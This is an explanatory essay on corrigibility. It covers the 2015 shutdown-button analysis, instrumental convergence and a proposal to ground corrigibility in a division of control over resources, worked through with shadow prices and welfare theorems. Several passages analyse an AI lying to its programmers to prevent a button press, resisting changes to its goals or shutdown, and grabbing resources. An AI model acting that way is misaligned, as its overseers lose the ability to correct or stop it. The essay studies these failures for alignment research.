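# Corrigibility as respect for property rights that most goals would agree on

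## Background: corrigibility, instrumental goals and the property-rights proposal

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and to help them do so. Researchers have treated it as a distinct problem since 2014, because the standard theory of rational agents predicts that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to resist. In January 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, suggested a way around this prediction, and discussion in the comments under their post put it in economic terms. The idea is that planners with very different goals would divide control over resources in much the same way. An AI that respected this division would interfere with almost no one's plans, and so would be corrigible towards nearly everyone.

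### What corrigibility asks of an AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, released the founding paper in October 2014. In its announcement, *New paper* (2014), MIRI described corrigibility as a new problem area. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the word to an AI that goes along with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They ask at least four things of it:

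1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

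The words "what its creators regard as" matter because an AI that accepts only the corrections it agrees with does not meet the definition. Soares and colleagues describe an AI tasked with maximising people's internal satisfaction, whose designers expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist when the designers tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. It treats what people tell it as data about how to reach its goal, and has no reason to accept their verdict that the goal was a mistake.

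To show how hard the requirements are to meet, the same authors strip the problem down to one button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent's score is its ordinary performance. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed reward *c* for shutting down. Now suppose the agent has some manipulative option, a lie for instance, that lowers the chance of a press by δ and costs χ in performance. Let *p* be the probability that the button stays unpressed when the agent behaves normally, and *v* the agent's performance after the lie. Lying raises the expected score whenever

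δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ.

Suppose normal performance is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, and that lying reduces the value of normal performance by 1 but cuts the chance of a button press from 50% to 10%. The left side is then 39.6 and the right side 0.5, so the agent lies. Raising *c* to 300 reverses the incentive, so the agent does best by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting *c* equal to the value of carrying on removes both incentives in this small model and leaves the agent indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues examined this kind of indifference and concluded that none of the proposals they considered provably met all their conditions.

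They also warn against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that could gain from misleading its programmers would still have an incentive to search for forms of influence that the penalty's definition misses. They want a design in which the incentive to resist never arises. Much of the appeal of the property-rights proposal is that its constraints are supposed to come out of ordinary planning, so nobody has to add them separately.

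According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single goal with five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people at the top and the ordinary task at the bottom. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for the human's decision in a one-round game about an off switch, and extends the result, with a bounded chance of failure, to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The "five criteria" in that work are the 2015 paper's conditions for the shutdown button, not the four general requirements above.

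Other writers use the word more broadly. Paul Christiano's 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, uses it "in the broadest possible sense", for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them clarify their preferences, and helps them acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them". So one influential account of corrigibility included control over resources well before the property-rights proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, suspects that corrigibility has a "simple core" that would produce the separate behaviours. Christiano put the odds at about even that there is a clean concept that people can articulate in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. MIRI's later essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also describes the aim broadly, as an AI that reliably wants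 to help and cooperate with its programmers, even while its other goals are imperfect.

Whichever sense of corrigibility one prefers, a corrigible AI accepts corrections from some person or group, usually called its *principal*. In the 2015 paper, the principal is the team of programmers.

### Why shared means look like bad news

A *terminal goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or subgoal, is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. For someone who wants only a chocolate cake, the cake is a terminal goal and buying cocoa powder is an instrumental one.

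*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. Bostrom also argued that, in principle, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. If both theses are right, we can infer little about an AI's final goals from the fact that it is very capable, but a fair amount about the means it will pursue. A machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips would both do better if they had more computers, energy and money, and if they stayed switched on.

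Soares and colleagues explain why this counts against corrigibility. Suppose an agent maximises some function U, and its programmers now want to replace U with U\*. After the change the agent would work for U\*, and less of what U measures would come about. The agent can only judge the change by U at the time, so it counts the change as a loss. This holds even if the agent knows that the programmers meant U\* all along. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, a tendency Omohundro calls goal-content integrity. Shutdown is also a loss, since an agent that is off achieves little of anything, and deceiving the programmers may be the easiest way to prevent both. The drive for resources makes matters worse, because energy and machines that an AI takes for its own project are no longer available to other people, including those who might want to stop it.

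Christiano does not think the argument covers every design. An AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers it to. It has no long-term objective to protect from the overseer. The problem remains for agents that pursue long-term objectives of their own, and Wentworth and Lorell's observation about subgoals would be most surprising if it held for these agents.

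### Entitlement, title and possession

The economic version of the idea needs a notion of property that does not depend on courts. A *property right* here is an entitlement to decide how to use a resource, which others are supposed to respect. In a rented flat, the tenant decides who comes in, where the furniture goes and whether to turn on the heating. The landlord has legal title but no say over the furniture. A friend who waters the plants while the tenant is away for a week has possession of the rooms but is not entitled to repaint them. The landlord keeps other entitlements, such as the right to sell, so several people can hold different rights in the same flat.

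A *division of control* specifies who decides about which resource. In the forum discussion, resources include allowances to emit noise or heat, and even to run conscious minds. The proposal concerns rights that an AI respects, and the AI need not own anything itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), by contrast, want the law to let AIs make contracts and hold property, to lower the risk of conflict with humans.

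### From a forum post to property rights

On 24 January 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* on the AI Alignment Forum. They pointed out that a sensible agent pursuing a subgoal, such as a cook preparing one part of a meal, avoids spoiling the other things its larger goal requires. They extended this point to a restaurant kitchen with many cooks, and then to *general corrigibility*, which means not hindering the plans of most agents around, whatever their top-level goals. If most plans rely on the same few means, an AI that leaves those means intact and available will mostly leave the plans intact too. Convergence on the same means, which had seemed to be the source of the problem, would therefore make the AI considerate. They also suggested that perhaps a mind needs no terminal goal, and that one could build an AI whose top-level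 goals are of the same friendly kind as subgoals. They hoped that the properties people want from corrigibility would then all come "from a single coherent underlying concept", which is close to what Yudkowsky had been looking for.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost any purpose. A co-author replied that the convergence they were after lay mainly in the constraints on subgoals, which would rule out a grab for resources if it would interfere with a wide variety of other goals. The commenter then restated the idea, and the answer was "Yup, exactly". In this restatement, a planner that builds paperclip factories can check every move against the final goal of making paperclips, which takes a lot of computation when many projects run at once, or it can confine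 each project to local, reversible changes that are unlikely to ruin anything else. If planning in a complex world brings out some natural kind of confinement, the commenter suggested, one might build agents that always observe it, whatever they are working on.

Another commenter described the idea in terms of markets. Suppose a single dominant AI cannot work out the best joint plan for every motion of every robot it runs. It could plan by simulating a market, with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and other scarce resources, and let each part of the plan buy what it needs. Corrigibility would then be something like "abiding by this particular system of (virtual) property rights". The rights are virtual because no second party owns anything and the market is only a method of calculation. A further comment accepted most of this but doubted that a planner could put a price on every kind of harm,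 such as damage to its reputation in a human society that reacts in chaotic ways. In such cases, a planner might do better to be cautious and consider exceptions one by one. This commenter was therefore less inclined to expect the hard constraints of the original post. The authors' side replied that the hard constraints were mostly an illustration. In the market picture, the underlying idea was that, across many top-level goals, "there are convergent ways of carving up 'property rights'", and a system could be generally corrigible by respecting them.

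The property-rights form of the proposal consists of little more than a few sentences near the end of a comment thread, written by people who described their own picture as hand-wavy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), a survey of ways to define manipulation, Steven Byrnes classifies the post under impact minimisation, the family of proposals for AIs that change the world as little as their task allows. Wentworth and Lorell had distinguished their AI from simple versions of that approach because it would also work to make its behaviour predictable and easy for others to inspect.

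### The argument in five premises

Nobody in the thread wrote the argument out step by step. It seems to need the following.

1. A subgoal carries constraints against hindering other subgoals. An agent that buys cocoa in order to bake has a reason not to wreck the oven on the way out.
2. These constraints amount to a division of control over resources. Keeping clear of the other subgoals comes down to leaving each of them the use of what the overall plan assigns to it, or paying the going price.
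3. Most top-level goals lead to much the same division. A planner who wanted paperclips and a planner who wanted cathedrals would draw the lines between their subgoals in roughly the same places.
4. It is possible to build an agent that respects this division without a terminal goal that overrides it.
5. People can correct such an agent. Because it respects the division, they can redirect it, change it or turn it off, and it will not obstruct or deceive them.

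The first two premises concern a single planner, whose subgoals all serve the same end, so there are no rival interests. The third premise extends the argument to separate people, because an AI can respect a division of control without knowing or sharing their goals only if that division does not depend much on the goals. The fifth premise must also connect two different meanings of corrigibility. General corrigibility is a disposition towards whoever happens to be around, with no specified principal, whereas the four requirements of 2015 describe what an AI owes to particular people, who may want to stop it in the middle of a task that is not in anyone else's way.

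## Why an instrumental goal comes with constraints

Wentworth and Lorell give two examples from cooking for the first premise, that a subgoal carries constraints against hindering other subgoals. Simple arithmetic is enough to check both examples and to show the limits of the claim.

### The cake and the restaurant

A baker wants one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. After the cake is done, the baker won't mind if the oven melts or the leftover milk spills. But first the baker has to go out for cocoa powder, because there is none in the cupboard. During this errand the same accidents would matter a great deal, because the baker still needs the oven and the milk to make the cake.

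Let V(*s*) be the baker's best available chance of finishing the cake when the errand for cocoa leaves the kitchen in condition *s*. V might be 0.95 with cocoa, eggs and a working oven, but it is 0 if the oven has melted, even with cocoa. The baker compares ways of getting cocoa by their effect on V, which also depends on the oven, the eggs and the milk. The larger plan therefore constrains how the baker gets the cocoa. Once the cake is finished, V equals 1 whatever happens there, so these constraints end and the baker has no further reason to look after the kitchen.

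Wentworth and Lorell imagine a chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes a subgoal. The chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to preserve ingredients and tools that a wide range of dishes might need. Other chefs in the kitchen will waste time searching if the eggs are not where they expect them, so the chef should either put the eggs back in the usual place or tell the others where they are. Baking the cake therefore comes with three constraints. The chef should leave other subgoals the resources they need, behave predictably, and make information about the work available.

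Nearly every dish also needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this one cake might grab all of these at the start, but one who cares about the restaurant keeps them available to the other chefs and clears a counter for them when well placed to do so. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this takes no "special sauce", meaning that nobody has to add consideration for colleagues as a separate motive.

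### An example with twelve eggs

Suppose the kitchen has 12 eggs. A slow cake recipe uses 4, and a fast one uses 9 but saves time worth 3. There is a 50% chance that another customer will order a dish that needs 6 eggs and is worth 20 to the restaurant.

| Recipe | Eggs left | Time saved | Expected value of the later order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

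If the cake is the chef's terminal goal, the later order doesn't matter and the fast recipe is better by 3. If the chef is baking the cake for the restaurant, the fast recipe gains 3 but loses 10 in expectation, so the chef should use the slow one. The two chefs have the same baking skill and the same eggs, and differ only in whether the cake serves a further goal.

The same calculation explains the constraints on information. Suppose the chef uses the slow recipe but leaves the remaining 8 eggs in a back room, where a colleague would have only a 60% chance of finding them in time. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4, which is more than the fast recipe would have saved. The chef can avoid this loss by putting the eggs on their usual shelf or telling the colleague where they are.

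The constraint in this example is less firm than the word suggests. It is closer to a charge for each egg, which economists would express as a price, than to a ban on using eggs. The fast recipe would be the better choice if the chance of the later order fell below 15%, or if someone could fetch more eggs at short notice for 2, because the expected cost of running out would then be only 1. With 15 eggs in the kitchen, the constraint would disappear, since the fast recipe would leave 6.

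### Corrigibility as tool-ness

Wentworth and Lorell had reached a similar view seven months earlier by thinking about screwdrivers. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (June 2024), they complained that existing lists of requirements for corrigibility seemed scattered, with no concept behind them. They suggested that a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool.

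The theory comes from a companion post, *What is a Tool?* (2024). People usually solve problems with partial plans. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas may plan to take the main road down the Central Valley, turn off around Bakersfield and cross the Mojave Desert, without deciding where to buy petrol, which exits to take, or whether to stop at the museum in Boron. These are gaps in the plan, subproblems that the driver expects to solve later. Different plans often have similar gaps. Many plans, for example, require somebody to remove a screw at some point. A tool is something that makes a cluster of similar gaps easy to fill.

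Leaving gaps in a plan only works if the plan is *modular*, meaning that the driver can fill one gap without having to reconsider the others. The choice of exit in Bakersfield hardly affects the route out of San Francisco, and where the choices do interact, it is through a few quantities such as the time left in the day. If every choice depended closely on every other, the driver would have to make them all before setting off.

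A good tool has to preserve this independence. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back may turn screws well, but it is no good for building wooden houses. A less dangerous model might flick the lights on and off, speed up the growth of the nearest patch of grass and post pictures of the user's hand on Instagram, but a builder would still prefer an ordinary one. The maker of a screwdriver, like the chef who does not know tomorrow's orders, cannot know which plans the tool will serve, so it must be free of troublesome side effects across a wide range of them.

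Wentworth and Lorell say that nearly all problems in practice require people to be able to see what is happening and change course, because nearly everything is easier to get right with feedback. They do not make this part of the definition of a tool. A drill that gives no feedback when the resistance suddenly rises, for example, will strip screws and crack wood. This is a weaker basis for accepting correction than the 2015 definition of corrigibility, which makes accepting correction central. If a drill became so reliable that feedback no longer improved the result, this reason for letting the user intervene would no longer apply. Lorell leans slightly towards thinking that corrigibility requires that people can inspect and correct the inside of the system as well as its output, while Wentworth leans slightly against.

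*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) defines corrigibility more narrowly, as only the absence of resistance to having one's goals changed. It assigns the preference for low-impact, reversible actions to a separate problem, safe exploration, because designers could in principle write low impact into an ordinary ranking of outcomes, by favouring end states that resemble the starting state and are easy to return from. They cannot easily do the same for willingness to be modified. If that is right, a screwdriver without side effects illustrates safe exploration, the easier of the two problems.

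### Why a subproblem may differ in type from an outermost objective

In a footnote to *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a subproblem comes with unstated conditions. A person who goes out to buy yoghurt also intends not to spend all their savings, die on the way or turn Japan into computing hardware. Nobody lists these conditions, because they are part of what makes buying yoghurt a subproblem of a larger plan. An outermost objective, one that serves nothing beyond itself, has no such conditions. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the two are of different types, roughly as a number differs from a list of numbers. An outermost objective ranks complete outcomes, whereas a subproblem consists of a target and some conditions that stand in for the rest of the plan.

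The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. V is an ordinary objective, and a solver who knew the entire plan could calculate it for every way of buying yoghurt and choose the way with the highest value. A commenter under the post suggested a similar definition, in which a subproblem is a utility function that closely matches the outermost objective within a narrow domain. But someone who fills a gap often doesn't know the entire plan, so they can't calculate V and have to rely on the conditions instead. A shop assistant can fetch yoghurt without knowing what the customer intends to cook, as long as the assistant understands what not to do while fetching it. This is much of what makes the idea interesting for AI, since nobody knows how to write down everything that people want.

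It also limits what one can ask of such an AI. Wentworth and Lorell hold that the person in charge must still choose the problem and break it into usable pieces. "Figure out what I should want, and then do that" is not a subproblem, because there is no larger plan for it to fit into. For the same reason, they say, nobody can hand all of AI alignment to a corrigible AI.

### Whether the restraint reaches people outside the plan

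Max Harms, who has argued that developers should give a very capable AI corrigibility as its only goal, was the commenter who predicted a universe of batteries, computers and robots. Harms accepted part of the first premise. He agreed that whoever carries out a large plan needs to be able to stop and change its parts without supervising them constantly, which naturally pushes any agent-like part to resemble a corrigible agent. But he objected that the chefs in the restaurant already share an end. Two agents who know they share an end will coordinate and keep each other informed anyway, so Harms saw no need to explain this with instrumental goals.

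Wentworth and Lorell had conceded something similar, since their devoted chef might be content to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms thought this was the crux. Nobody expects an agent to build itself limbs that disobey it, but the question for AI is whether people can build something that remains like a limb while becoming vastly more powerful than its supervisors. Harms also noticed that the restaurant had no owner, although somebody presumably steers the chefs towards their shared goal.

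The egg example supports Harms on predictability and openness. If the colleague who wants the other eggs were instead a rival who profits from whatever the restaurant loses, the chef would have good reason to hide the eggs and say nothing about tomorrow's menu. Another commenter in the same discussion made the general point that an agent with adversaries benefits from being hard to predict, distrusting what others tell it, winning quickly and taking resources from elsewhere. Baking the cake is a subgoal in both cases, so being a subgoal cannot by itself explain the chef's openness.

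The reply to Harms was that the objection concerned subagents, whereas the proposal concerned subgoals. On this view, the terminal goal is an optimisation problem, and each subgoal is a smaller problem with added constraints that keep it from interfering with the rest. The constraints exist even if a single agent does all the work. This answers the charge that instrumental goals explain nothing, since the baker with the empty cupboard works alone and still has reason not to damage the oven, but it doesn't resolve the taxi driver case. A further reply described the central idea as behaving as though others nearby were also working towards one's own terminal goal. Extending this behaviour to strangers who are working towards something else requires the third premise.

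### When the larger goal overrides a subgoal

Respect for other people's subgoals has limits, even among people who share a final goal. A commenter gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation, to add seats or replace equipment. The other chefs can't cook or earn while the kitchen is shut. Suppose the restaurant makes 10 a week, the work takes four weeks and costs 60, and the restaurant makes 15 a week afterwards. The closure costs 100 in total, including lost earnings, and the extra 5 a week recovers that twenty weeks after reopening. A head chef who cares about the restaurant's long-term success should go ahead, even though the closure blocks all the other chefs' subgoals.

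One commenter accepted the point and replied with a weaker claim, that we should expect a well-constructed part of a larger process to allow shutdown and not subvert the process, but shouldn't assume it will have every property people want from corrigibility. Another commenter noted that these two properties originally motivated the research, so getting them would be significant.

Corrigibility and keeping clear of other people's subgoals had looked alike in the restaurant, but this example separates them. The cooks are corrigible because they stop work when the head chef tells them to. The head chef is not keeping clear of anybody's subgoals and has no reason to. Some of what the cooks lose, such as the wages they live on, was never a subgoal of the restaurant, so the head chef may leave it out when deciding. An AI whose large-scale plan included people's projects could have the same reasons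 as the head chef for interfering with them.

Another objection in the thread is that subgoals are not friendlier in themselves. A higher goal tends to produce several subgoals at once, none important enough to override the rest, and the restraint in the cake case may come entirely from this competition. The example's numbers support this, because if the later order were worth 4 instead of 20, the restaurant would lose only 2 in expectation from the fast recipe, and the chef should use up the eggs. The objection is more an accurate account of how the first premise works than a refutation of it. It implies that an AI would protect a person's project only to the extent that the project matters to the AI's plan. Wentworth and Lorell hope to do without a terminal goal, but the commenter concluded that the highest goal would itself need competitors, and that one of them would have to be the good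 of humans.

### What the constraints protect

To avoid interfering with subgoals it does not know about, an agent needs some way to recognise what they depend on. One commenter proposed an answer based on modularity. Subgoals are only useful if the world is modular, since a baker can shop for cocoa while ignoring nearly everything else only if nearly everything else does not interfere. But actions must also be able to break the modularity. If the pattern of what influences what were fixed, no action could disturb it, so an agent would not need to take care to preserve it.

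The commenter calls facts that determine which other things influence each other second-order variables. The main example is position. Most objects affect only the objects near them, so moving an object changes what it can affect. In the kitchen, the baker can treat the errand as a separate problem only while the equipment is in the right place and in working order. The commenter suggests that an agent respects other subgoals by leaving these variables as it found them.

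This has the advantage that the agent doesn't need to know what anyone is cooking. But it works better for tools than for ingredients. Many cooks can use the same oven in turn if each leaves it in order. Tidying up doesn't replace the eggs a chef has put in a cake, so to decide how many to use, the chef needs to estimate what they are worth to everyone else.

The proposal also assumes that plans divide into subgoals at similar points, whatever their purpose. One commenter in the thread had looked for such points by hand, splitting personal goals into subgoals, splitting those again, and checking whether the pieces looked like natural abstractions, meaning concepts that very different minds would tend to form because of how the world is structured. The pieces did not, and the commenter became more pessimistic. While writing this up, however, the commenter decided that a few worked examples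 were not much evidence. That seems fair, since people rarely split their own plans with other goals in mind.

Wentworth and Lorell had no proof to counter this. In *What is a Tool?* they describe agreement between minds about the gaps in plans as "a wide-open problem", which is complicated further because tools change the plans people make. Someone who owns a screwdriver makes more plans that involve screws, so a new tool can alter the existing clusters of subproblems or create new ones. An AI that could do much of people's work would presumably alter these clusters more than any screwdriver has, so it is risky to infer the boundaries it should respect from plans people made before it arrived.

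For further work, they proposed breaking a class of optimisation problems into subproblems and writing out the constraints each part needs to avoid damaging the others, then repeating this with other classes and looking for patterns. When asked in 2024 where to begin, they pointed to the standard mathematical methods for decomposing an optimisation problem.

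## Prices and property rights inside a single planner

The chef with twelve eggs needed something like a price for each egg. The commenter who compared corrigibility to abiding by virtual property rights applied the same idea to everything a single AI controls. To avoid planning every robot's motions jointly, the AI would run an internal market. It would go through its decisions one at a time, look for changes that "make money" at the current prices, adjust the prices and start again. A project that needed robots would buy their time rather than taking it from another project.

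If this is right, it supports the second premise, that the constraints on subgoals amount to a division of control over resources. Prices do reduce computation. Ten projects can share 12 robot-hours, in whole hours, in 646,646 ways. Once an hour has a price, the planner can compare 13 options for each project separately, or 130 in all. A computer could easily handle either number, but the first grows far faster as projects and resources are added.

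The commenter suspected that a theorem connects the best solution of such a problem with a system of prices, and guessed that it involved Lagrange multipliers. Such a theorem exists, but it holds only under certain conditions.

### How a price splits a problem

Suppose the AI has 12 robot-hours to divide between two projects. Spending *a* hours on project A yields 10*a* − *a*²/2, and spending *b* hours on project B yields 8*b* − *b*²/2. Each extra hour on a project adds less than the one before. With unlimited robot-hours, the AI would spend 10 on A and 8 on B, which is 6 more hours than it has.

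The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit of 12 hours with a charge λ for each hour. The planner looks for the largest value of the *Lagrangian*,

L = 10*a* − *a*²/2 + 8*b* − *b*²/2 + λ(12 − *a* − *b*).

The terms can be regrouped as

L = (10*a* − *a*²/2 − λ*a*) + (8*b* − *b*²/2 − λ*b*) + 12λ.

The first bracket contains only *a* and the second only *b*, so once λ is fixed, the planner can solve each project's part separately. Mathematicians call this decomposition. The first bracket is largest when 10 − *a* = λ and the second when 8 − *b* = λ. In both projects, work should continue until one more hour would add only as much as its price, λ.

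The remaining task is to find the charge at which the two projects together use exactly 12 hours. Adding the two conditions gives 18 − 2λ = 12, so λ = 3, *a* = 7 and *b* = 5. The total yield is 73. The planner could also find this price by trial and error:

| Price per hour | Best hours for A | Best hours for B | Hours used | Both projects' earnings after paying, plus the value of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
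| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 74 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 73 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 74 |

At a price of 2 the projects would use too many hours, so the price has to rise, and at 4 some robots would stand idle. The last column also identifies the right price, because its value is lowest there and equals the best total yield. The lecture notes *Games and Duality* show that this works for convex problems in general (roughly, problems without economies of scale). The planner can in principle find the multipliers by solving a second problem, the *dual* of the first.

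*Optimization with an equality constraint* shows that the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. Economists therefore call it a *shadow price*. The encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* defines this as the value of a resource to the decision maker, and adds that it often equals the market price but can differ from it. In the example, a thirteenth robot-hour would raise the best total from 73 to 75.75. This gain is slightly less than the multiplier of 3 because the value of extra time falls a little during that hour. With 18 hours or more, the multiplier would be 0, since neither project could use any more time.

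The commenter also gave an example from business. If a couch takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres, the firm charges it 0.1% of the upkeep. According to the commenter, firms rarely do this, and those that do make much better decisions. But the example also shows how easily a firm can charge the wrong price, because 0.1% of the upkeep reflects the average cost of the floor rather than its shadow price. The shadow price is 0 in a half-empty warehouse, where another couch displaces nothing. In a full warehouse, it depends on what the firm could have earned from the goods it turned away, which may be far more than the upkeep.

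A planner also has to keep track of what each price includes. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* criticises the usual definition, the most one should pay for another unit of a resource, because the shadow price is already net of any costs counted in the projects' yields. Suppose the yields of A and B are what remains after paying 1 per hour for electricity. The shadow price of 3 is then the most the planner should pay for a robot-hour without electricity. The planner should accept an hour with electricity included for 3.50, because that hour is worth up to 4.

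### Heat, and a change of goal

So far, A and B affect each other only by competing for robots. Now suppose that work on A gives off heat that lowers B's yield by 1 for each hour spent on A. This is an externality, an effect on others that prices don't reflect. If the planner keeps the price of 3 and ignores the heat, it still spends 7 hours on A and 5 on B, and the total yield falls from 73 to 66.

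The commenter proposes to "privatize" externalities by inventing an allowance for each harmful effect. A needs one heat allowance for every hour of work, and the price of an allowance is 1, equal to the damage it permits. The conditions become 10 − *a* = λ + 1 and 8 − *b* = λ. The planner now spends 6.5 hours on A and 5.5 on B, at a price of 2.50 per robot-hour, and the total rises to 66.25. The improvement is small, but the planner can again work on each project separately, because two prices contain everything it needs to know about B when it plans A.

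Suppose the planner's goal changes so that B's yield counts twice as much in the original problem, without heat. The best division is now 6 hours each, at a price of 4. The robot-hour is still the priced resource, and each project should still use hours until another would add no more than the price. An AI that had learned to respect the first planner's market would therefore know to pay for robot-hours under the second planner, but it would be wrong about their price and how many each project should get.

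This fits the restaurant example, where the constraint on using the eggs also depended on how much the later order was worth. Planners with different goals might well agree on which resources are scarce, which makes the convergence that Wentworth and Lorell hope for easier. But it is harder in another respect, because the planners would also have to agree on who should have those resources, and that requires much more agreement.

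The price of the heat allowance depends on the goal even more directly. It is the damage to B multiplied by B's weight in the goal, so it doubles when the weight doubles. If the goal gives B no weight, the price is zero and the planner doesn't limit A's emissions. The taxi driver in another city, whom the devoted chef might be content to harm, is in B's position. An internal market puts a price on harm to someone only if the planner's goal already counts that harm as a loss, or if the person can do something that affects the goal.

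### When no price gives the best plan

The robot-hours problem is convex because returns diminish smoothly in both projects. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves that suitable multipliers exist for convex problems. For a planner maximising a yield, convexity means roughly that a mix of two feasible plans is also feasible and at least as good as the average of the two. The proof uses the curve that relates the best achievable result to the amount of the resource. In a convex problem this curve bends only one way, so a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the price.

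Many real projects come in lumps, and then the argument can fail. Suppose the planner still has 12 robot-hours but has three different projects:

- The bridge takes 8 hours and yields 45, but half a bridge yields nothing.
- The tower also takes 8 hours and yields 40, and half a tower is equally worthless.
- Cleaning yields 2 per hour, for as many hours as the planner likes.

The best plan is to build the bridge and spend the remaining 4 hours on cleaning, for a total of 53. If each project is decided separately, no hourly price produces this plan. Cleaning is worth doing only at a price of 2 or less, but at that price the tower also looks worth building, and there aren't enough hours for both the bridge and the tower. At a price of 5.50, the bridge goes ahead and the tower does not, but 4 hours go unused. The shadow price is still well defined at 2, since one more hour would go to cleaning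 and add 2 to the total.

The planner could make the market work by instead selling one block of 8 hours at a price between 40 and 45, and 4 single hours at 2 each. But to know that it should offer a block of 8, the planner has to look at the projects together first, and prices were meant to make that unnecessary. A different set of projects would call for different blocks.

Whether a price can enforce a limit on a resource can depend on how the planner measures the resource. In *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* the conditions fail for one problem because its constraint involves √*x*, which is not a convex function. Consider a planner who wants as much *x* as possible, subject to √*x* being at most 2, which is the same as *x* being at most 4. A price on *x* works, because at a price of 1 per unit, 4 units are as good as any other amount. But if the price is on √*x*, the charge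 grows so slowly for large amounts that the planner would always want more. So the claim that a planner will discover a natural system of property rights needs an account of how the planner chooses the units.

Another worry is that the internal market was meant for a planner with limited computing power. A more capable planner that can compare joint plans directly has a reason to overrule the market whenever it finds something better, such as the bridge with cleaning. Harms makes a related point about training, which he expects to favour keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks, because this helps with almost anything, and to discourage thinking only locally. Keeping track of bottlenecks fits the market picture, since a shadow price measures how tight a bottleneck is. But a project that considers only its own part of the problem and a list of prices is thinking locally, so training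 for competence would work against it. A capable AI might therefore know all the prices without letting them restrict what it does.

One could reply that more capable planners also take on larger problems, so they may always need some such division of work. That seems plausible for the motions of individual robots, but it is less reassuring for the few very large decisions, where a planner can most easily compare the alternatives directly.

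### The welfare theorems and the forum's claims

Another commenter replied that the suspected theorem was real and made a much stronger claim, that any process optimising the use of scarce resources is equivalent to a free market of agents who each maximise their own utility. The commenter assumed only that people prefer more of a good to less and that their demand for it doesn't depend on whether other people have it. The argument relied on duality and the two welfare theorems of economics.

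Both theorems relate *Pareto efficient* allocations to *competitive equilibria*. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and chooses the best option they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply meets demand.

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem requires that each person would always prefer some small change in their consumption, and that there is a market for everything people care about, so no externalities remain. It doesn't require convexity.

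The second welfare theorem is a converse of the first. Any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium at some prices, provided that someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. The theorem requires people's preferences and firms' production possibilities to be convex, along with some technical conditions. Economies of scale, for example, can make the theorem fail.

The forum reply left out this condition. It also relied on the equality between a problem and its dual, which likewise holds for convex problems but can fail for others. In the bridge example, the best result is 53, while the lowest value of the dual is 65, at a price of 5 per hour. So the strong claim that every optimum corresponds to a market is false as it stands.

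A third participant asked what happens when people do care about what others have. The answer in the thread was that there may be no equilibrium, so the allocation problem may have no solution or several. In the example given, a rich person buys a designer handbag, and a poorer person buys one to look rich. The bag is no longer exclusive, so the rich person gives it up, and then the poorer person has no use for it either. Now nobody has the bag, so it seems exclusive again and the cycle repeats.

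An allocation problem can have a solution even when the market never settles. Suppose a bag costs 1 to make. The rich person values it at 5 if nobody else has one and at nothing otherwise, while the poorer person values it at 3 only if the rich person also has one. At a price of 1 the market has no equilibrium, so the cycle never ends. But a planner in charge of both people can compare the four possible allocations and find that exactly one is best. If only the rich person has a bag, the total gain is 4, compared with 1 if both have bags.

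The planner can even reconcile the two by giving exclusivity its own price. If the poorer person has to pay a further 5 for the damage to the rich person's enjoyment, the bag is no longer worth buying and the cycle stops. The commenter who proposed the internal market had this kind of remedy in mind. To do this, the planner must charge different buyers different amounts for the same bag and know how much each of them cares about the other.

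The thread's other example was a choice between two social media platforms that become more valuable as more people use them. A planner could make either one expensive to move everyone to the other. Having everyone on one platform, whichever it is, is better than splitting people between them, so the problem is not convex. The prices depend on which platform the planner has already chosen, so the planner cannot use them to make that choice.

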